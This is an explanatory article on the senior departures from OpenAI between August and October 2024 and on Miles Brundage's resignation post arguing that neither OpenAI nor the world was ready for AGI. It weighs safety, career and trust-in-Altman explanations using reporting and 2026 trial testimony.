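# OpenAI's departures of August to October 2024 and Miles Brundage on readiness for AGI

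## Who left OpenAI between August and October 2024, and what they said

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations, including some from Elon Musk and the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman. Its stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2024 OpenAI still had an unusual legal structure, described in *Mira Murati’s exit sets the stage for OpenAI’s reinvention* (Meyer and Goldman, 2024). A nonprofit, whose first duty was to develop AGI safely, controlled a for-profit company that employed all the staff. Outside investors in the for-profit company could claim a share of any profits, up to a cap set when they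 invested.

The nonprofit's board could therefore dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 it fired Sam Altman, saying that it had lost trust in him, and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Microsoft and other investors pushed back, and five days after the firing Altman was reinstated and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, who had been deeply involved in the firing, left the company. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, resigned within days. That team worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI dissolved it after both leaders left. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024) quotes Leike as writing that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities "for some time". He also accused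 the company of letting safety "take a backseat to shiny products". People who followed OpenAI had that complaint in mind when other senior people began to leave in August.

Two technical terms come up repeatedly in what they said. Alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend and remain under human control. Post-training follows a model's main training, in which a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Developers then adjust the model's behaviour to make it more helpful and safer, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Alignment and post-training overlap in practice, and one of the people who left had run both.

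| Date in 2024 | Person | Position at OpenAI | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | John Schulman | Co-founder, head of alignment science, co-lead of post-training | Leaving for Anthropic |
| Early August | Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president | Leave until the end of the year |
| 25 September | Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Leaving |
| 25 September | Bob McGrew | Chief research officer | Leaving |
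| 25 September | Barret Zoph | Vice president of research, head of post-training | Leaving |
| October | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Leaving; OpenAI breaks up his team |

### Schulman goes to Anthropic

John Schulman announced his departure in a note to colleagues that he posted on X on 5 August, Pacific time. He had joined the founding team in 2015, straight from a doctorate at Berkeley on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), and had never worked for another company. By 2024 he was helping to lead post-training and overseeing safety efforts as head of alignment science, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024). He also sat on the safety and security committee that OpenAI set up shortly after Leike left. Schulman went to Anthropic, a direct competitor that former OpenAI leaders had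 founded in 2021 and that Leike had already joined.

Schulman said he was leaving to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and "return to hands-on technical work", which he thought he could do at Anthropic alongside people absorbed in the same questions. He wrote that the decision was personal, that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research", and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". In the same note, which CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To ‘Gain New Perspectives’* reproduces, he wrote that post-training was "in good hands" and that he would keep rooting for his old colleagues. Altman replied that Schulman was "a brilliant researcher" and a great friend.

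Schulman could sincerely praise OpenAI's support for alignment and still move to another company to work on it. After years of running teams, he may simply have wanted to do research again, as he said. But he shared his farewell with colleagues and the public at the same time, and a message like that is unlikely to include grievances. It is good evidence of the reason he was prepared to give, but it doesn't establish as well that he had no other.

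A few hours later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced a sabbatical through the end of the year, his "first time to relax since co-founding OpenAI 9 years ago". He added that the company still had a safe AGI to build. Of the eleven co-founders, only Altman, Brockman and the researcher Wojciech Zaremba remained at OpenAI after Schulman's exit, and Brockman's leave meant that only two were at work. The same day, Musk revived a lawsuit accusing Altman and Brockman of putting profit ahead of the public good. A jury heard the case in 2026.

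### Three resignations in a day

Murati told Altman on the morning of Wednesday 25 September that she was leaving, and announced it publicly a few hours later. She had previously worked at Tesla, joined OpenAI in 2018 and led its technical work through the release of ChatGPT. Shacknews' *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati is leaving the AI company* (2024) prints her full note, in which she said she was leaving because she wanted to "create the time and space to do my own exploration". She wrote that there was never an ideal time to go but this one felt right, and pointed to the recent releases of a speech-to-speech feature and o1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. She said she would focus for now on a smooth handover.

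Murati had only praise for OpenAI's safety record. She said the company had taken safety research "from the theoretical realm into practical applications" and that its models were more robust and better aligned than before. She thanked Altman and Brockman for trusting her to run the technical organisation. She did not name a next employer or project, and her word "exploration" is vague enough to fit almost any motive, including a plan to start a company.

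Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph followed that evening. Silicon UK's *More OpenAI Exec Departures Amid Fundraising, Restructuring* quotes from both their notes. McGrew, after eight years at OpenAI, wrote that "it is time for me to take a break". According to TubeGraph's machine-generated summary of a later podcast interview, he felt he had achieved the goals he had set himself, especially with the release of o1-preview, the first public version of o1. He also found the job hard and thought it was a good moment to hand over to a new generation. The summary agrees with the note he wrote at the time.

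In his farewell note, quoted in Maginative (2024), Zoph recalled that he had joined OpenAI just before ChatGPT's release and had built the post-training team from scratch with Schulman. He called the moment "a natural point for me to explore new opportunities outside of OpenAI" and wrote that leaving was a personal decision about the next phase of his career. Schulman had used almost the same words seven weeks earlier. Such wording is probably just common in farewell notes, so readers can learn very little about either man from it.

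Altman posted a note to staff shortly after 5 p.m. Pacific time. He wrote that the three had decided "independently of each other and amicably". He said the timing of Murati's decision made it sensible to announce all the departures at once and hand over to new leaders together. According to Altman, Murati had wanted to leave while the company was doing well. He described leadership changes as normal in a fast-growing company and leading OpenAI as "all-consuming", but added, "I obviously won't pretend it's natural for this one to be so abrupt". Silicon UK reports that he had not known of the resignations in advance.

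Altman's claim that the three decided independently does not rule out a shared reason for leaving. He did not discuss any reasons beyond the demands of the work. He also had the most to gain if people reacted calmly to the departures.

The same note announced changes to the company's leadership. Mark Chen, previously head of frontiers research, became senior vice president of research and would lead the research organisation with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Joshua Achiam became head of mission alignment, a new post responsible for keeping the company's culture and operations true to its goals. Matt Knight became chief information security officer. Nobody took Murati's title that day. The technical leaders would report to Altman, who had spent recent months on other matters and planned to spend more time on technology and products.

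Achiam, by then OpenAI's chief futurist, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026). Brockman returned from his leave. In August 2026 the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described him as running OpenAI's daily operations, with Altman still chief executive.

The departures came while OpenAI was seeking $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. *OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati is stepping down* (Brice, 2024) lists Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia among the reported backers. The money depended on a restructuring. Under the plan that Reuters reported on the day Murati resigned, the for-profit company would become a benefit corporation, a business with a social purpose written into its charter, and the nonprofit would keep a minority stake but lose control. The plan would also remove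 the cap on investors' profits and give Altman shares for the first time. Silicon UK noted that it was unclear whether the exits might trigger a "material adverse change" clause, which lets investors back out if a company's condition worsens before a deal closes. Meyer and Goldman inferred instead that investors would probably welcome a leadership free of anyone associated with Altman's firing. In the statements the press quoted, none of the three who left gave the funding or the restructuring as a reason.

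A month later Miles Brundage left, and OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led. Unlike the others, he explained his reasons at length, in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*.

### Where Schulman, Murati, Zoph and McGrew went

Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about six months. In February 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup after brief stint* (Goldman, 2025) cited two people with knowledge of the move, who said he was joining the company Murati was setting up, which did not yet have a public name. The company, Thinking Machines Lab, made him its chief scientist. He did not explain the change. His second move weakens the simple explanation that he went to Anthropic because only Anthropic took alignment seriously, though it does not show that he was dissatisfied there. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion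 startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) does not include him among the six departures it lists, and news reports from later in 2026 record no further move.

Murati's "exploration" quickly became a company. By October 2024, within weeks of resigning, she was in talks to raise more than $100 million. Zoph became a co-founder and the chief technology officer, and by the following February he, Murati and Schulman were all at the startup. The later partnership casts slight doubt on Altman's word "independently", but it doesn't show what Murati and Zoph had discussed before 25 September, since colleagues who leave at the same time have good reason to look for one another afterwards.

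Murati remains chief executive of Thinking Machines, which raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. Its first product, Tinker, helps researchers adapt openly available language models to particular tasks. In June 2026, in her first public appearance in 18 months, she previewed the company's "interaction models" and argued that AI has too few structural checks, as Dina (2026) reported in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*. By September 2026 the company was discussing a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. In November, Стаценко (2026) reported in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that the company planned to raise $5 billion and had lost a third of its team.

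Zoph has moved most often. On 14 January 2026 OpenAI announced that he was returning, along with Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, two other members of Thinking Machines' founding team. The two companies gave conflicting accounts of how he left Thinking Machines. The publication Core Memory reported that Murati told her staff she had fired him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, wrote to her own staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati had fired him on the Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct. Kahn and Goldman could get no on-the-record comment from Zoph or either company, and the allegation remains unproven. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the wider exits from Thinking Machines had more to do with money than anything else.

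Barret Zoph's second spell at OpenAI, where he ran sales of AI to businesses, ended in June after five months, according to The Verge's *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*. On 26 August he said he would join Google DeepMind as vice president of research (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, 2026, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*). He had spent six years at Google before OpenAI hired him. Senior researchers often move between AI companies, so a resignation is weak evidence of a quarrel. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists Zoph's June exit alongside those of Noam Shazeer, who left DeepMind for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper, who left DeepMind for Anthropic two days later.

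After his break, McGrew stopped building general-purpose models and co-founded Arda, a startup that applies AI to manufacturing. In March 2026 Arda was raising money at a $700 million valuation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Research Chief Aims to Bring AI to Manufacturing*. By its public launch in October, it had raised $232 million and was valued at $1.5 billion. The weapons maker Anduril already uses its factory software. McGrew's ambition is "a fully automated version of Shenzhen in West Texas", as quoted by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI’s former research chief launches Arda at a $1.5bn valuation*.

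## Whether the departures were about safety

Schulman, Murati, McGrew and Zoph left OpenAI without complaining in public about safety. Reporters and former colleagues still looked for such a complaint because Leike had made one in May and because OpenAI had since released a major new model against the wishes of some staff. The departures have three possible explanations: safety work may have been losing ground to products, each person may simply have made a career decision, or some of them may have stopped trusting Altman. All three could be true of the same person, so evidence for one does not refute the others.

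### Safety work against products

Daniel Kokotajlo was a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. In an interview with Goldman (2024) for *Exodus at OpenAI*, he estimated that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety, meaning ways to keep a future AGI from causing a catastrophe, and that only about 16 of them remained by August 2024. He did not think those who left had coordinated, but saw people as "sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

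He also said that safety researchers were losing influence. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say over what was fit to publish. According to *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), the company grew from fewer than 800 employees in November 2023 to nearly 1,800 by the following October, and many of the newcomers worked in product management and sales. If Kokotajlo's numbers are right, AGI safety staff fell from about 4% of the company to about 1% in under a year.

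But this count comes from one former employee, who was already a critic of the company. It includes Schulman, who had written that lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving. Kokotajlo could not speak to everyone's reasons and only suspected that they resembled his own. He had left because he thought OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready to handle it. He also said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to other teams, where they could do similar work. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

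The figure also covers only one kind of safety work. Kahn and colleagues later wrote that nearly half of OpenAI's "safety researchers" had resigned, a much broader claim than Kokotajlo's. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people at the company worked on safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). His total included teams that build safeguards for current products and investigate misuse. Kolter and Kokotajlo could both be right, since a company can hire many people to make its chatbot safe while losing those who study how to control AGI.

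### Career decisions at a growing company

The strongest argument that these were ordinary career decisions is that this explanation fits everything the four people said and needs no hidden motive. Senior researchers become managers when a company more than doubles in size within a year, which fits Schulman's wish for technical work and McGrew's for a break. All four could expect investors or rival companies to compete for them, as their later careers confirmed. Altman's account of three independent and amicable decisions is also consistent with this explanation.

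Murati's spokesperson was more specific than her farewell note. The spokesperson told Kahn and colleagues that Murati was "coming off big wins" and "felt it was the right time to step away". The spokesperson also said that burnout, management problems and the rush to release models had played no part in her decision, and that handling conflicts among staff was a normal part of a senior executive's job.

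The current and former employees who spoke to Kahn and colleagues all asked for anonymity because they feared breaching nondisclosure clauses in their employment or exit agreements. People leaving OpenAI therefore had legal as well as social reasons to be discreet. Kokotajlo and Leike still criticised the company openly, but discretion was easier for anyone who hoped to hire from OpenAI or work there again.

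### Distrust of Altman

People can distrust a chief executive without objecting to the company's safety policy. They may think the tests are long enough and the rules strong enough, but doubt that he will follow the rules or tell the truth about them. A longer testing period would do little to reassure them, though it would satisfy someone who objects to the policy because the tests are too short.

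Most of the evidence of distrust concerns Murati. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, relays Karen Hao's account in The Atlantic that Murati told staff in 2023 she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". The New York Times reported in March 2024 that she wrote Altman a memo about his leadership and later took her concerns to the board. Through a lawyer, Murati denied contacting the board to get him fired. She later told staff that directors had approached her and that she had given them "feedback" she had already given Altman.

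The distrust may have been mutual. On the day the board fired Altman, Murati told a staff meeting that she had known about the firing for 12 hours, while the other executives said they had learned of it only from the announcement. Some of Altman's supporters thought she should have warned him. Anonymous sources told Kahn and colleagues that employees later speculated that Altman considered her disloyal. This is second-hand gossip about what Altman thought, but it does suggest that her position had become uncomfortable.

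Brockman also caused strain. He had no fixed area of responsibility, and the same sources said he joined projects uninvited and messaged staff at all hours, after which Murati had to calm her teams. One source said he was "voluntold" to take his sabbatical, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had told him to take time off. OpenAI said the decision was entirely Brockman's. These grievances were about how the company's leaders behaved, and a person could resign over them without being worried about AI risk.

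### The disputes over GPT-4o and o1

If safety was behind the departures, the most likely triggers were the releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in September. OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o, which could converse by voice and interpret images, on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Anonymous sources told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Google. One said teams had only nine days for safety tests and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. Safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time, the source said. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but this time she told them the date could not move.

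According to the same reporting, the tests were not quite complete at launch, though the safety team had preliminarily judged GPT-4o safe to release. After the launch, a safety researcher found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's views or get them to act. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium", but the researcher told colleagues that it might be "high". OpenAI had promised not to release a model rated "high" in any category.

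OpenAI replied that it had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process" and that its release dates depended only on its internal safety and readiness procedures. It accepted that the later tests gave worse results but said a flaw in those tests had produced them. Kahn and colleagues don't give the scores or describe the flaw, so outsiders can't judge who was right. OpenAI also said that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. Use on that scale would expose crude failures, but there would be few visible signs if a model nudged people's opinions.

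The accounts of the nine days, the pleas to Murati and the researcher's warning all come from anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal had reported parts of the timeline earlier, and Kahn and colleagues confirmed those parts with several sources of their own. The details are therefore unlikely to have been made up, although the two publications may have spoken to some of the same people.

The evidence about o1 is more limited. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September, 13 days before Murati, McGrew and Zoph resigned. One anonymous source told Kahn and colleagues that some staff considered the model too inconsistent and not safe enough to release. The source also said that many of the teams under Murati thought o1 had not yet been made into a product, but that Altman overruled them because he wanted to impress investors in the funding round. Zoph's post-training team was still refining o1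 after the launch, although it normally finished that work beforehand.

Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, defended the release on the record. Both sat on the board committee that oversees safety and security. They said that o1 had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" at every step of its development and that OpenAI had delivered it safely. They had access that journalists lacked, but they were vouching for a process they were responsible for overseeing. Their statement doesn't contradict the claim that staff objected, since a board can hear objections and reasonably decide against them.

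"Not ready" could also mean either unfinished or unsafe. A model that gives erratic answers is unfinished but not necessarily dangerous. Post-training addresses both problems, so we can't tell which one remained just because Zoph's team was still working. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, the only named insider to describe a fight over o1, did not mention safety. He wrote on X that he and Zoph had had "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1". Compute is the processing power needed to train models.

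The two episodes are fairly good evidence that commercial deadlines were limiting safety testing at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about why anyone resigned. Murati herself refused the extra time in the GPT-4o dispute, perhaps under pressure from above. Her farewell note named o1 among the company's recent successes, and McGrew later counted it among his achievements. Schulman left before o1 came out. Kahn and colleagues wrote that the pressures "seem to have taken a toll on Murati", an inference her spokesperson rejected.

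### Murati's sworn testimony

Murati next spoke about Altman in a deposition, which is testimony given under oath before a trial. Jurors watched a video of it on 6 May 2026 in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, *Musk v. Altman*, which had begun in Oakland, California, in April.

Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, described the part of Murati's testimony that concerned safety most directly. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new GPT model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models' risks internally before release. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, and found that what he and Altman were saying "were not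 the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the Deployment Safety Board reviewed the model.

This is a serious allegation, and Murati made it under penalty of perjury. But by her account the review took place, and she complained that Altman had misinformed her about a safety procedure. She did not describe OpenAI releasing an unchecked model or criticise the board or its standards. Her testimony therefore fits the distrust explanation better than the idea that she thought OpenAI's safety policies were too weak. Altman could also have misunderstood his lawyers, and Murati could testify only to what he and Kwon had told her.

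Murati said her criticism was also "completely management related", and that she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and "not undermine my ability to do my job". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reproduces the reporter Mike Isaac's notes from the courtroom. Asked whether by autumn 2023 she had found Altman candid and truthful with her, Murati paused for a long time and answered, "not always". She agreed that he had undermined her and had set executives against one another.

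Her complaints went back to at least 2022. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, quotes from a list dated 30 September 2022, which Murati apparently gave to Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" over projects and people was causing chaos, and that staff kept having to change priorities. She asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly so that she did not hear of them from others. She also objected that the company's main goal had become $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not mind how it got there. Her objection about revenue is close to the worry that products were crowding out the mission, but in the sentence before it she complained that OpenAI was not in the habit of doing what its users wanted. She was asking for a better-run company, partly one that paid more attention to its customers.

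Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that in 2023 she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors to justify firing him. She feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Her signature was the first on the letter in which more than 750 employees threatened to leave unless the board gave way. The former director Helen Toner sharply criticized this conduct, testifying that Murati's concerns had strengthened the board's case against Altman and that Murati then seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her own team so.

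Altman testified on 12 May. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that he said under cross-examination, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He told the court he had not meant to deceive the board and regretted the misunderstandings. Neither Axios nor KTVU reports him answering Murati's specific claim about the Deployment Safety Board. Kolter testified the same day that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. He joined OpenAI's board only weeks before Murati resigned, so he had little first-hand knowledge of the period she described.

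Peters, Field, Harrison Dupré and Khaleej Times all covered Murati's deposition, but none of their accounts includes her reason for leaving in September 2024. Harrison Dupré presents her exit as a consequence of Altman's return to power, but that is the reporter's interpretation. Murati had put her complaints in writing two years before she resigned, and she stayed for ten months after Altman came back. Distrust may well have made her more willing to leave, but it cannot by itself explain the timing.

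### The verdict of 18 May 2026

Musk had accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves by turning OpenAI into a moneymaking business. The nine jurors took about two hours to find that he had sued too late under the statute of limitations. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said that a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding.

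The jurors answered only the timing questions on their verdict form and did not decide the allegations themselves, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) explains. Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Reports from that week do not confirm that he had filed an appeal.

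Therefore, neither OpenAI's victory nor Musk's complaint about the deadline shows whether Murati's testimony was true. A ruling on the merits would not have settled why people left in 2024 either, because the claims concerned charitable money and who profited from it. The judge had also made clear early on that she did not want the trial to become a debate about the dangers of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The trial is useful for this question because it made sworn statements and old documents public.

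### What would tell the explanations apart

Brundage published his reasons for leaving, so his case needs the least guesswork. For the other four, the most useful evidence would be messages and decisions from before they resigned, because hindsight and tact could affect what they say in later interviews.

Schulman praised OpenAI's leaders for their support. Records showing that they had refused his requests for staff, computing power or testing time would cast doubt on that praise. Kokotajlo's count doesn't, because it shows only that Schulman left, not why. Until such records appear, Schulman's own explanation is the best available.

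In Murati's case, the date she decided to leave matters most. If she decided before the summer of 2024, the argument over o1 cannot have been the cause. If she was already planning a company, the career explanation becomes stronger. Messages from early September in which she objected to o1 as unsafe, if any surfaced, would instead suggest that safety was a reason. The evidence shows that she distrusted Altman in some respects, but nobody has shown that this was why she resigned.

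Almost nothing is known about McGrew beyond what he said himself. He was chief research officer when OpenAI released o1, but no report cites a source, named or anonymous, on whether he thought the model was ready or whether he trusted Altman. Zaremba's post mentions him only in connection with a reprimand about conduct with a colleague. No evidence contradicts the reasons he gave for leaving.

Zoph's case is harder to judge, because he ran the team that was still working on o1 after its release. He must have known better than almost anyone whether it was finished, but nobody has reported what he advised. His known quarrel with Zaremba was over computing power. He returned to OpenAI under Altman in January 2026, which makes a deep objection to the company's safety practices or its chief executive less likely. It does not rule one out, since he was leaving Thinking Machines on bad terms and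 may have had other reasons to return. An account of what he told Altman before 12 September 2024 would be better evidence than any of this.

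## Brundage's judgement that no one was ready for AGI

Brundage published his resignation post on 23 October 2024, two days before his last day. He was leaving what he called "essentially my dream job", advising OpenAI's executives and board on AGI readiness. Before OpenAI, he had earned a doctorate at Arizona State University on the human and social side of science and technology, done research at Oxford and worked at the US Department of Energy. He joined OpenAI in 2018 as a research scientist on the policy team, and later became head of policy research and then senior adviser for AGI readiness.

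His teams worked on both product releases and research. According to Brundage, they started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. They also drove the first several system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Their papers dealt with AI agents, the regulation of frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) and compute governance, which uses control over AI chips as a policy tool. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that Brundage's job had narrowed over the years from such present-day matters to handling a future superhuman AGI.

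### Why he left

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving OpenAI and found it hard to say which mattered most. One was that he couldn't do all the research he thought important while working there. He had no time for several topics, and OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on all of them. He accepted that a company may limit what its staff publish, and had helped write OpenAI's own rules, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a newsletter article about his exit, concluded that OpenAI was policing his publications "too harshly", which is stronger than anything he wrote. He gave no example of a paper that OpenAI had blocked or changed, so outsiders can't tell how strict the limits were.

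He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen that way. He wrote that people were "right to question policy ideas coming from industry" because of the money at stake. OpenAI had offered his next project funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and had promised not to review his work before publication. He had not decided whether to accept, since the support might compromise his independence.

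Brundage's last reason for leaving was that he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told the executives and the board a good deal about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were. Obsolete quotes an X user who concluded that Brundage must have seen that the leaders weren't listening, because he would surely have more to say in future. That may be right, but an adviser can also reach the point where repeating himself achieves little, even with an attentive audience. Knowing what he advised and what OpenAI did about it would help to settle this, but his post does not list the gaps.

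Journalists suggested other motives. Meyer pointed out that OpenAI had hired senior policy people above or alongside Brundage, and that its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, was taking over his economics team. Meyer speculated that losing that team "may" have been the final straw. Obsolete suggested a possible link to the plan to restructure OpenAI, noting that in 2019 Brundage had at first worried about the creation of the for-profit company. Brundage did not mention the restructuring in his post.

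Obsolete also suggested that Brundage might have held back criticism to avoid scaring safety-minded people away from a company they could still influence. His post is equally consistent with that theory and with his having few complaints. Altman and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's former general counsel, commented on drafts of the post, which is a reason to expect tact.

### What he meant by "ready"

In his best-known sentence, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He was answering his own question about how OpenAI and the world were doing on AGI readiness. He used "ready for AGI" to mean something like being able "to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems".

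That definition covers two kinds of readiness. A company is ready if it can look after the powerful systems it builds and releases, and the world is ready if it can manage what those systems do, partly by regulating OpenAI and its rivals. Either could be ready without the other. A careful company could release a safe model into a country with no plan for the jobs it would replace. A country with a well-run regulator could still have a company whose security was too weak to stop thieves from copying a dangerous model.

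He then distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready "at the relevant time". Nobody had built AGI by October 2024, so being unready then did not rule out being ready in time. Brundage gave a verdict only on present readiness. He wrote that whether OpenAI and the world were on track depended on how safety and security culture developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, how AI capabilities progressed and how hard safety turned out to be. He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board steps in the right direction.

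Brundage wrote that the remaining gaps were large enough that he expected to work on AI policy for the rest of his career. He also thought that dangerous systems were only a few years away. Together, these remarks suggest that he was worried about the timing, although he did not predict failure.

Brundage disliked the term "AGI". He called it "overloaded" and thought it encouraged yes-or-no thinking, as if AI would be harmless one day and world-changing the next. His team had been developing a framework of AI levels, and he hoped to publish a paper on it with OpenAI. On this view, readiness is also a matter of degree. A company might have adequate safeguards for a model that answers questions but not for one that can run a business unsupervised.

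### What the headlines left out

Futurism's *The world is also not ready* took its headline from Brundage's post and presented him as warning that nobody was ready for what was coming. The quotation is accurate, but in his next sentence Brundage wrote that he did not think this was "a controversial statement among OpenAI's leadership". A reader who saw only the headline would picture a whistleblower contradicting his employers. Meyer did report the remark about OpenAI's leadership, near the end of a long article.

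Brundage was describing other people's opinions, but he was well placed to know them, and Altman had commented on a draft. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI wrote that "technical work inside individual labs will not be enough" and called for shared standards, including on when development should slow or stop. The statement is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders thought two years earlier, but it makes Brundage's remark easier to believe.

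The leaders' agreement is only partly reassuring. They may have seen the gaps clearly and been working to close them, but they also kept building the technology that, by this account, they knew they were not ready for.

Most headlines also left out his career advice. He said people should work at OpenAI "in many/most cases". He especially recommended it to people who would work on safety and security, and to people who would build more capable models and use their influence to make that work safer. He reasoned that regulation settled few of the important decisions, so much depended on the people making them.

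Brundage was blunter with his colleagues. In his farewell message, which Obsolete reproduces, he wrote that "we only have so much time to uplevel our culture and processes". He told staff that they had an obligation to speak up, even when it was hard, and warned against groupthink. He thought people usually overestimate the downsides of raising a concern. He probably did not believe the company was beyond repair, since he urged people to join it and argue.

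### Whether anyone can check the claim

A critic could object that Brundage's judgement is too vague to be proved wrong. He did not specify a level of capability, a date or the safeguards required. "Increasingly capable" has no upper limit, so he could keep saying that OpenAI and governments were not ready however much they improved.

However, it is easier to show that someone is unready than to show that they are ready. An inspector doesn't need a complete definition of seaworthiness to stop a ship from sailing without lifeboats. Brundage identified some specific gaps in the government's readiness. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that oversees exports of advanced chips, was short of staff and money, and he wanted Congress to fund it so that "someone in the government will have some idea" where the chips went. Researchers can check whether officials can trace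 exported chips. If governing AI requires this, a government that can't do it is unready in at least that respect.

His claim about the companies is more open to the objection. He had described OpenAI's gaps to its executives and board but not to the public. He also judged every other frontier developer unready without giving evidence about any of them. Readers therefore had to rely on his authority as someone who had worked at one company for six years and studied the whole industry. The framework of levels might have helped, because it could have listed the safeguards required at each level of AI, and outsiders could then have looked for them.

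### The policies he wanted

Brundage thought AI was improving very quickly and that governments needed to act faster. He expected dozens of companies to have systems that could pose catastrophic risks within the "next few years at most". He did not show how he arrived at that number, but the forecast is the easiest one in the post to check. It left governments little time to set up new institutions, so he wanted them to use the legal powers they already had, and he wanted to influence how the European Union put its AI Act into practice.

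Brundage had changed his mind about forecasting. A few years earlier he had told effective altruists that predicting when AI would reach a given ability might not be the best use of their time, because many sensible policies would be the same whatever the date. By 2024 he had concluded that most policymakers won't act unless they feel that a problem is urgent, so somebody has to show them credibly that it is. He wanted this case to rest on measurements of AI's abilities, projected forward. People often dismissed such warnings as hype when they came from industry, which was another reason for him to leave it.

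Brundage argued that companies left alone would not necessarily give safety enough attention, because a developer that cuts corners gains an advantage while other people bear much of the risk. Competition makes this worse, because each company suspects its rivals of cutting corners, cannot check, and so feels pressure to do the same. He wanted regulation to bring private interests closer to public ones, and ways for companies to prove they were being safe without revealing valuable or dangerous secrets. He accepted that commercial pressure sometimes encourages safety, but thought it would be irresponsible to rely on it for risks that are unlikely, unfamiliar or spread thinly over many people.

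He asked Congress for money for the chip-export agency and "robust" funding for the US AI Safety Institute, so that the government could think more clearly about AI policy. He admitted that the field lacked many of the ideas it needed and that many existing proposals were bad or too vague to judge. For some of the good ideas that did exist, he thought only awareness or political will was missing.

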